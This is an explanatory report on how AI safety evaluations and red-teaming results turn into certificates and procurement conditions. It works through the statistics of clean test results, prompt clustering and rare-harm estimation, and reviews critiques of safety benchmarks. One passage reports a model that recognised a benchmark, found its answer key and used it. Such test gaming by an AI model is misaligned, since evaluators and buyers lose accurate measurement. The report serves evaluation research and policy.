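# How passed AI evaluations come to serve as certification in regulation and procurement

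## Evaluations, standards and certificates: what each one says

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI model or system does under stated conditions. The companies that build models run evaluations before release, and government institutes and independent laboratories run their own. Most consist of a list of questions or tasks, a rule for scoring the answers, and a final count. That count supports only the claim that a particular model did or did not do a particular thing under particular conditions. Regulators and large buyers usually need a yes-or-no answer, because they have to decide whether a company may sell a product or get a contract. Standards, audits and certificates are older methods of turning findings into decisions, and governments now apply them to AI.

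### What evaluators do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations considering AI use them to judge whether a system can do a particular job. People reading the results of the same test may therefore have quite different questions.

In an automated evaluation, software sends the prompts and grades the replies, often using a second language model as the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers in its *Best Practice* (2026) to write down in advance what they mean to measure and which aspects they leave out, because these choices limit what anyone can claim from the results. It also advises care in elicitation, the effort testers make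 to bring out what a model can do, because testers who use only default settings and clumsy prompts may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. In red-teaming, the other common method, people act as attackers, look for ways to make the model misbehave, and adjust their approach as they learn how it responds.

A clean result is a record that testers looked for a harmful behaviour and did not observe it. It means little without an account of how they tested for it.

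### From a requirement to a certificate

A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, or a method for checking them. Two such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write many of the technical standards used worldwide. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines most of the other terms used here.

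ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The maker or an outside body can carry it out. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, such as one in a law, a standard or a contract. The assessor checks whether the item meets the requirements. Judging whether the requirements are good ones is a separate task, usually done by someone else.

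Testing follows a set procedure to determine some characteristic of the thing being assessed. An audit is broader: the auditor gathers information, which may come from documents and interviews as well as tests, and judges how far the requirements are met. Somebody then reviews the evidence, decides whether the thing conforms, and, if so, issues a statement saying so. The statement is a declaration if the maker issues it, and certification if it comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) therefore concludes in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that certification requires an independent evaluation.

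A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as the maker. Buyers, including government purchasing offices, count as a "second party" because they want to use the product. Accreditation is a further layer, in which an authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial.

Every statement of conformity has a scope, which is the range of things or characteristics it covers. The statement does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee, so a law or a contract has to add one.

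Whether AI evaluations can support certification depends partly on what certification means. The UK's AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent" for certification in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The institute described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system, and by certification it meant a confident assurance that a system is safe. Certification in the ISO/IEC sense provides much less assurance. A body could properly certify that a model gave no harmful answer to a certain list of prompts, if that were the stated requirement. The problem arises when a reader takes such a certificate as assurance that the system is safe.

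### Product, process, management system

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate for an AI model would cover the measured behaviour of a specific version, such as how often it gives instructions for fraud when a user asks for them. A process certificate would cover how the developer makes the model, such as whether staff screen the training data and red-team each version before release. A management-system certificate covers the organisation. The auditor checks that the company has policies, makes named people responsible for them, keeps records and reviews its own mistakes.

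The certificates most businesses know are for management systems. The IAF, the international forum of accreditation bodies until it closed in January 2026, wrote in *What is certification?* (2021) that people associate certification above all with ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. Management-system certificates are the kind furthest from any product's behaviour, because they cover how an organisation runs itself. The same is true of AI's own management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In principle, a company could record a risk, assign it to a manager, follow its own procedure for accepting it, and keep its certificate while releasing a model that gives dangerous advice.

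Process certificates fall somewhere in between, and for a while nobody offered them for AI. *AI Certification* (2021), a survey of the programmes then running or in preparation, found that they examined development to varying degrees but that none certified the development process itself. The case for doing so is fairly strong, because developers replace their models often. A certificate for one version soon goes out of date, while a sound development process may last through several versions. But a sound process sometimes produces a bad model, and only testing the model will reveal this.

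### The appeal of a yes or no

Certificates appeal to officials with many bids to assess because checking that one exists and is in date takes minutes, while reading an evaluation properly takes days and a specialist. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy people about how they read AI test results. All the policy interviewees mentioned the need for clear takeaways, because people in policy jobs have little time to piece together the technical parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST staff concede that automated tests cannot serve every purpose but recommend them to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

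A fixed criterion is also predictable, so a company can work out beforehand what it will have to show and plan a release around it. Every bidder faces the same criterion, and a losing bidder can check that the official applied it. Shared rules save sellers money too. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for general readers, mentions that they spare exporters from repeating the same tests in each country. NTIA thought that a voluntary certificate, if rigorous and independent enough, could help buyers navigate the AI market and push vendors to compete on trustworthiness.

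According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), businesses that opposed compulsory evaluations told the agency that there were few standards to audit against, and one industry body put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The agency replied that independent evaluations check false claims and that governments can lower the cost, for example by sharing the work of writing audit standards.

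A harder objection is that one test cannot suit every use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework that would have organisations build evaluations around their own needs instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital would probably learn more that way. But vendors who took different tests would have no common score, and an official who must treat them equally would again have to read reports to compare them.

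### 520 prompts, followed down the line

Suppose a company has built a chat model called Wren 2.1. In March 2026, two testers at an independent laboratory send it 520 requests for help with fraud or with writing malicious software. They send each request once, in plain English, and do not try to persuade the model to comply when it refuses. The model has no web access or other tools. The graders find no harmful answers. The figure of 520 comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which uses it because it is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

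The laboratory's report contains all of this, and it needs to. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on both the model and how the testers elicited the answers, how they scored them, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how they drew the sample. A change in any of these testing choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a report to identify the item and the method and to give the relevant dates, the sampling plan where it matters, and a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018), a checklist of these requirements, recommends also telling readers not to reproduce the report except in full. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* says that a laboratory and its customer cannot agree in writing to leave out the statement about items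 tested, because every reader has to see that the results do not extend to other items and do not amount to product certification.

Published AI results are seldom documented nearly this well. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the run. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete. Wren's report is therefore better than most, which gives the chain from evaluation to certificate a favourable start.

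The company's press office now writes a public summary: "In independent tests in March 2026, Wren 2 gave no harmful answer to any of 520 requests for help with fraud or malware." The summary omits the model version, so "Wren 2" also covers versions 2.2 and 2.3, which the company will release over the summer and nobody has tested. Such loose labels are common; Reuel and colleagues had to sort out results filed under "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

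The certificate also leaves out how much effort the testers made, including the fact that nobody pushed the model hard. This omission is serious because effort can affect what testers find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change red-teaming results. The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers by effort, and has low confidence that the lightest tier, automated tests that take a few days, shows the most a model can do.

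A reviewer at a certification body then reads the full report, finds that the model meets the scheme's requirement on harmful output, and the body issues a certificate that reads, "Wren 2 text chat, tested March 2026, meets the scheme's requirement on resistance to harmful use." The certificate describes fraud and malware as "harmful use", which a reader might well take to cover weapons or self-harm. It also omits the sample size, because a requirement is either met or not. A model with 520 clean answers would get the same certificate as one with 50,000, although 520 clean answers are fair evidence against a common failure and almost none against a rare one.

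In November a city benefits office wants an assistant for its staff, and a supplier offers one that runs on Wren 2. The supplier ticks yes to the question "Does the product hold an AI safety certificate?" on the purchasing form. That answer doesn't record when Wren 2 was tested or in what setting. The office's assistant will work in three languages, read claimants' files and search the web. The AI Security Institute lists new tools and web search among the reasons to test a system again. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST tells readers not to expect results from its own testing programme to carry over to new data and tasks, and not to present a result as an endorsement by the agency or the US government. The purchasing form has no room for such a warning. It would also have accepted a management-system certificate, which the supplier could hold without anyone having tested Wren.

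Each person in this story, without lying, shortened a true statement for a reader with less time, which is what certificates are for. The shortening does little harm with kettles, because kettles from the same production line behave much alike and boil water the same way in every kitchen. Certificates suit language models less well, because the details omitted between March and November can change the result.

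### How a pass gets into law

A passed evaluation has only practical weight until a rule attaches a legal consequence to it. Lawmakers and public bodies do this in five ways, including presumptions, pass marks and thresholds. Under a presumption, the authorities treat a maker who has followed a recognised standard as having met the law, unless someone shows otherwise. With a pass mark, a regulator sets in advance the score a model must reach. With a threshold, extra duties usually apply to a model that scores above a set line or took more than a set amount of computing power to train, so the developer may prefer a low result.

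The fourth way is an audit result, where a favourable finding from an outside auditor fulfils a duty or protects the company in a later dispute. The last is the purchasing condition, as in the benefits office, where a supplier can't get the contract without the pass. The five differ in who has to reopen the question if the pass was misleading. Under a presumption, whoever doubts the product has to do this. A buyer is better placed because it can ask for the laboratory's full report before it signs, though this only helps if someone in the office has time to read it.

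## What a clean test result proves, in numbers

Suppose someone at the benefits office asks for the laboratory's full report on Wren 2.1 and finds that the model gave no harmful answers to 520 requests for help with fraud or malware. Anyone can work out fairly exactly what this result proves, mostly with school mathematics.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the model's true rate of harm, the fraction of requests of this kind that it would answer harmfully over a very long run. Nobody knows p, so we use the test to learn about it. The chance of a harmless answer to any one request is 1 − p. If the requests are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on the next, the chance of two harmless answers in a row is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

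The false-certification probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the chance that a model with a true harm rate of p shows no harm in a test of n requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred requests has a chance of 0.99⁵²⁰, about 0.5%, of giving no harmful answers in a test of 520 requests. For a model with a rate of one in a thousand, the chance is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%.

Kaur works out the same probability for tests of other sizes:

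| True rate of harm | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The two right-hand columns describe tests far bigger than any of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, the largest of which has 2,100 items. To keep the false-certification probability below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for a rate of one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts.

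### From a clean sheet to an upper bound

In practice testers have the clean sheet and want to know p. The usual approach is to ask how high p could be before a clean sheet would become surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a chance below 5%. The tester therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 requests this comes to 0.57%, or about one in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the equation simplifies to np = 3 and the upper bound to 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

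The 95% attached to such a bound means that a tester who always follows this procedure will state too low a bound at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that Wren's rate has a 95% probability of lying below 0.57%, though people often read it that way. Every rate below the bound remains possible, including zero and one in a thousand. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method for any count of harms, gives only a trivial lower limit of zero when no harmful sample turns up.

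Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published an article about it, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites for the point that observing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Drug-safety staff now routinely use the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the highest plausible rate of a side effect that did not appear in the trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see the claim "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

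If customers sent Wren 10,000 requests like those in the test every day, 57 harmful answers a day would still be compatible with the laboratory's bound of one in 174. The largest services handle far more requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur thousands of times a day.

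### How far a clean result should move anyone's mind

An official can't work out from an upper bound how much more confident to be than before the test. To calculate that, Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about the model. In one, its harm rate is elevated, at some value u, and in the other it is acceptable, at a lower value s. Kaur mostly sets s at half of u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most commonly claimed in safety reports.

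The chance of a clean sheet is (1 − u)ⁿ if the rate is elevated and (1 − s)ⁿ if it is acceptable. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

[(1 − u)/(1 − s)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio to get their odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of one in a thousand and an acceptable rate of one in two thousand, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who started at 50–50 should now put the chance of the elevated rate at about 43%, which is too high to support a certificate. With an elevated rate of one in a hundred and an acceptable rate of one in two hundred, the ratio is about 0.07, and the same person should lower their estimate from 50% to about 7%.

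A tester can also run the calculation backwards and find the number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen target t:

n ≥ ln t / ln[(1 − u)/(1 − s)], or roughly ln(1/t) / (u − s)

The rough version shows why rare harms cost so much to test for. The gap between the two rates is in the denominator, and when both rates are tiny the gap is tiny too. Kaur uses the formula to draw up a table of claims, which lists how many clean prompts a laboratory needs before it may make each one:

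| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated bound, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The false-certification probability is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
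| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Wren's 520 prompts are enough to support every claim in the first column except the hundredfold one. In the other columns they support only the upper bound, which is one in 174 in every column. For a harm with a rate of one in ten thousand, Kaur thinks a laboratory should publish that bound instead of announcing that it observed no harmful outputs.

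A laboratory tests for a harm because it doesn't know the rate, so it can't simply look up the matching column in the table, though Kaur sometimes writes as if it could. It is more useful to start with the rate that would be intolerable, as decided by whoever sets the requirement, and then check whether the test was large enough for a clean result to be evidence against that rate.

The required number of prompts can exceed what anyone could run, and Kaur sets that limit, for the sake of argument, at 100,000 roughly independent trials. The lowest rate at which a clean result could still halve the odds is then about 1.4 in 100,000, or one in 72,000. For a regulator who wants a hundredfold reduction, the lowest rate is about one in 11,000. Below these rates, no benchmark of up to 100,000 trials can reduce the odds by the desired amount, however varied its prompts. Nobody has good measurements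 of how often models help with chemical or biological weapons, so Kaur does not claim that the rate is this low. If it is, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for bigger benchmarks in that area and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### One failure against 520 successes

Kaur finds that whether one harmful answer is stronger evidence than many harmless ones depends on the rate of harmful answers. If the elevated rate is one in a thousand, a test with no harmful answers to 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model has that rate by 0.77, while one harmful answer among the 520 multiplies them by 1.54. The single failure is the stronger evidence here, and the difference grows as the rates get smaller, because a clean result comes closer to leaving the odds unchanged while one failure comes closer to doubling them.

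A clean result on n prompts and a single observed harm carry equal weight as evidence when the elevated rate is about ln 2 divided by n, if the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. For 520 prompts, this elevated rate is 0.133%, or one in 750, and for 100,000 prompts it is about one in 144,000. At higher elevated rates, the clean result is the stronger evidence. At one in a hundred, Kaur puts its weight at 1.4 times that of a single observed harm, on a logarithmic scale.

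This last result is correct but easy to misunderstand. In 520 answers, a model with a harmful-answer rate of one in a hundred would give about five harmful ones, and a model with half that rate would give between two and three. Seeing only one therefore also shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis. By Kaur's formula, this happens whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.27%, so at one in a hundred Kaur is comparing two reassuring results, of which the clean one is more reassuring. The two results shift the odds in opposite directions, with the clean result shifting them further, only when the elevated rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%.

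Some evaluations test whether a model can do something at all, such as give working instructions for a nerve agent. A clean result is almost no evidence that it can't, however many tests were run, because a model that has the ability but rarely shows it would usually pass too. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model has the ability. If their procedure would wrongly confirm such a finding one time in twenty, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 20. Kaur warns against comparing that figure with the 0.77 for a clean benchmark, because the two relate to different questions.

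### How much evidence is enough

The target t may look like a matter of taste, but Kaur derives it from two other quantities. One is the loss ratio L, the cost of releasing a model that is in fact unsafe divided by the cost of delaying one that is fine. The other is the prior odds O, the odds on the elevated rate before the test. It makes sense to release the model only if the expected loss from releasing it is no greater than the expected loss from waiting, which is the case when the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Since those odds are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the clean result has to bring the ratio down to

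t = 1/(L × O)

If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds, t is 0.01 and the last row of the table applies. The regulator then needs 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is one in a hundred, and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand.

The prior odds affect the answer as much as the costs do. If the same regulator had thought beforehand that the elevated rate was ten times as likely as the acceptable one, the required number would rise from 915 to 1,372. If they had put the odds on the elevated rate at only 1 to 100, t would be 1 and they could release the model without testing it. Two officials can therefore see the same clean result, agree about the costs, and properly reach opposite decisions because they started with different odds. The record should include both the odds and the costs beside the result, because a certificate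 that reads only "meets the requirement" depends on someone's view of them without stating it.

### What counts as a trial

All of this assumes independent trials, but test prompts are seldom independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce variations on a few themes, and a model that refuses one request for a phishing email will probably refuse the next nine. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that lies between families. The grouping makes no difference if ρ is 0, but each family counts as only one prompt if ρ is 1.

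The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. In Kaur's example, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 produce a design effect of 3.4, which would reduce Wren's 520 prompts to an effective sample of about 153. The rule of three then gives a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. This is only a rough guide, so for a published figure Kaur recommends a model that represents the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the harm rate vary between families. Any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely at a given harm rate, and therefore weaker evidence.

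The correction for clustering can be very large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and reports correlations of around 0.9 between questions on the same rule. The design effect was about 40, which left the equivalent of some 130 independent questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters in every benchmark it examined, and notes that people who write adversarial prompts often build them step by step around a known weakness. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites work by Evan Miller in which standard errors that allowed for clustering were more than three times the usual ones, which corresponds to a design effect above nine.

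AdvBench, the source of the 520 figure, looks particularly repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 45% of AdvBench prompts are near-identical at a strict similarity threshold and that only about 11% are unique at a looser one. If only those 11% counted, the sample would be 57 and the upper bound about 5%. Excluding the rest is probably too harsh, because models can respond very differently to rewordings of the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A near-copy can evidently add some information, but a similarity score alone does not show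 how much.

A similar problem arises when testers draw several answers to each prompt. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Counted by prompt, the failure rate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not give the number of bad responses, so nobody can calculate the rate per response from it. A buyer would want that rate because users receive individual responses.

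Drawing only one answer per request, as Wren's testers did, can also miss harmful behavior. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models. For each request, they first took a single answer, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 answers with normal randomness. On single answers, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B with 0.3% (one request). Over 10,000 answers, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Olmo with 17.9%. For many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was small but not zero, so a single answer was very unlikely to reveal it.

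When red-teamers adapt to the model's replies, the unit changes again, this time to the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the previous reply, has run one trial, because the messages depend on each other. A clean outcome means that one campaign failed. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different person or a different random seed, and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favour by counting individual messages as trials.

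One red-teaming campaign, however, can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. Suppose that a campaign extracts harm from 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model has elevated risk fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much if elevated-risk models produce harm on one prompt in a thousand. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure doesn't change the odds. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, not estimates for any real team. Testers can measure the success rate against elevated-risk models by running the campaign on a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost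 never publish how often their red-teamers succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

### Estimating rare harms without waiting for one

Kaur says the boundary would move if someone showed that adaptive methods need fewer trials than the formula implies as harms get rarer. Several groups are working on something close to this. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand, and they match the estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged but pause it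 partway through its answers, drop some of those that seem unlikely to become harmful, and make extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards harm.

These methods make rare harms easier to measure, but they don't yet overturn Kaur's argument. A 10- to 20-fold gain in efficiency lets a tester measure rates roughly 10 to 20 times lower, but the number of prompts in the table still grows tenfold for every tenfold drop in the rate. Both methods estimate the risk for one given prompt, and both need access to the model's internals, which an outside laboratory may not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some existing estimators often found no input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero, just as a clean test can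 record no failures when the true rate is above zero.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to the risk over many more queries. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the harm and how fast the highest of these probabilities rises as they add prompts, then extend the curve. Their forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900, came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That margin is wide for a certificate, but a clean count of 900 prompts gives no forecast of the risk at 90,000.

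### What a laboratory should report

Kaur turns all this into a reporting template, which a laboratory would fill in separately for each kind of harm. The laboratory would report the number of trials and of harmful results, counted in the same unit, and say what that unit is. It would report how many answers the testers drew per prompt, how strongly the prompts correlate, and the upper bound with and without a correction for that. It would also state its evidence threshold, with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it, the success rate of its procedure against a known dangerous model, and the strongest claim in the table that the test supports. Finally, it would say whether it suspects that the true rate is too low for any feasible test to detect. If so, it should declare that clean results cannot certify the model on this harm, and name the other evidence it relies on.

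The laboratory already has most of these figures when the test ends, so filling in the template mainly means writing them down. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harms and trials. None of the nine documents described how far the trials depended on each other.

### Are safety benchmarks close to worthless?

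Kaur wrote the paper partly against the view that safety benchmarks prove next to nothing. Critics have plenty to cite. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals, and that 81% looked only for risks defined in advance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One worried that the scores could give developers "a false sense" of safety, and another thought that companies often publish them for public relations. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback for their own companies' safety decisions, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common this is.

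Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the share of attacks that succeed often cannot support the claim that one system is safer than another, because studies define success differently or measure it badly. Confidence intervals alone do not fix this, they argue. They point out that defining a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" would be perfectly precise. A tester could also put a very tight bound on the rate of such answers, but it would not be a bound on harm. More realistic choices also affect the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) changed only the instructions to the language model that graded the answers, and the measured harmful rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If Wren's grader missed half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the true rate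 after a clean result would be 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

Kaur accepts these criticisms but calls it an overcorrection to conclude that benchmarks are worthless. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the false-certification probability below 5% for harms with a rate of around one in a hundred, but they are too small by several orders of magnitude for rare harms. Kaur proposes stating which claims a test supports instead of trusting or discarding it wholesale.

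Kaur is right about sampling, and the critics cited here do not really disagree. Yu and colleagues call benchmarks useful, and Chouldechova and colleagues object more to comparisons than to testing itself. Kaur's own figures are also least encouraging for comparisons. If an old model's harm rate is one in a hundred, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half that rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A company may therefore have good evidence that its model's harm rate is below one in a hundred, but very little evidence for its claim that the model is twice as safe as the last one.

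But Kaur uses "adequate" to mean only that the sample is large enough. Kaur lists two further conditions: the prompts must represent real use, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular wordings in the test. Adding more prompts of the same kind will not meet either condition, so the calculation does not answer the hibiscus objection.

Kaur acknowledges the paper's other limits. The mathematics is elementary and its core comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which is arguably an advantage because a purchasing office can check it with a calculator. The harm rates are a bigger weakness. Published estimates for leading models are sparse, and Kaur assumes the same rates for all eight suites, although one measures how often a model refuses harmless requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Each column in the table of claims assumes a rate, so the sample sizes do not depend on those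 estimates. But deciding whether today's suites are big enough for a particular harm requires an estimate to choose the right column, and there is hardly any data for the gravest harms.

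## Why a pass may not hold for the system in use

The calculations so far put an upper bound on how often Wren 2.1 would give a harmful answer to requests like the 520 in its test. The benefits office needs to know how its assistant will behave in November, when its own staff use it with claimants' files and a web search. However large the test was, an official who uses the result to predict this has to assume that the test measured the right harm, that its requests resemble real ones, that the testers tried hard enough to get harmful answers, that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested, and that the supplier is delivering what the laboratory tested.

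### The harm and the score

Most benchmarks measure a stand-in for the thing people care about. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how well such stand-ins work. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the leading models' scores had bunched closely together on 29 of them. Bunching was only a little less common on newer benchmarks, at 42.9% of those under two years old against 54.5% of those over five. Ulurmak and Kurban note that bunching doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, but if every leading model passes, a pass gives a buyer no reason to prefer one over another.

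A score can also rise for the wrong reason. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web research benchmark BrowseComp, guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark. It then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. This arguably took skill at web research, but not the kind the benchmark was meant to test.

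Biology is a good place to check whether a score predicts an outcome. Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and these scores have added to concern that a chatbot could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 of them had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Nobody taught either group the techniques, gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model making a virus: growing human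 cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

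Errors in the chat logs may explain why high benchmark scores led to so little practical benefit. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, mistakes that novices often can't spot but an expert might have. The benchmarks don't measure this problem because experts write the questions in technical language and nobody has to act on the answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

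The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, including two less closely tied to virus-making, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial does show that benchmark results and real outcomes can differ. In this case, the benchmarks suggested more danger than the novices could bring about. Another benchmark might understate the danger, and evaluators can only find out by measuring the outcome as well.

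### Test requests and real requests

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chat models. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by a neural network's representation of each sentence. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the users' queries. On other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so they don't share a standard for what a harmful request looks like.

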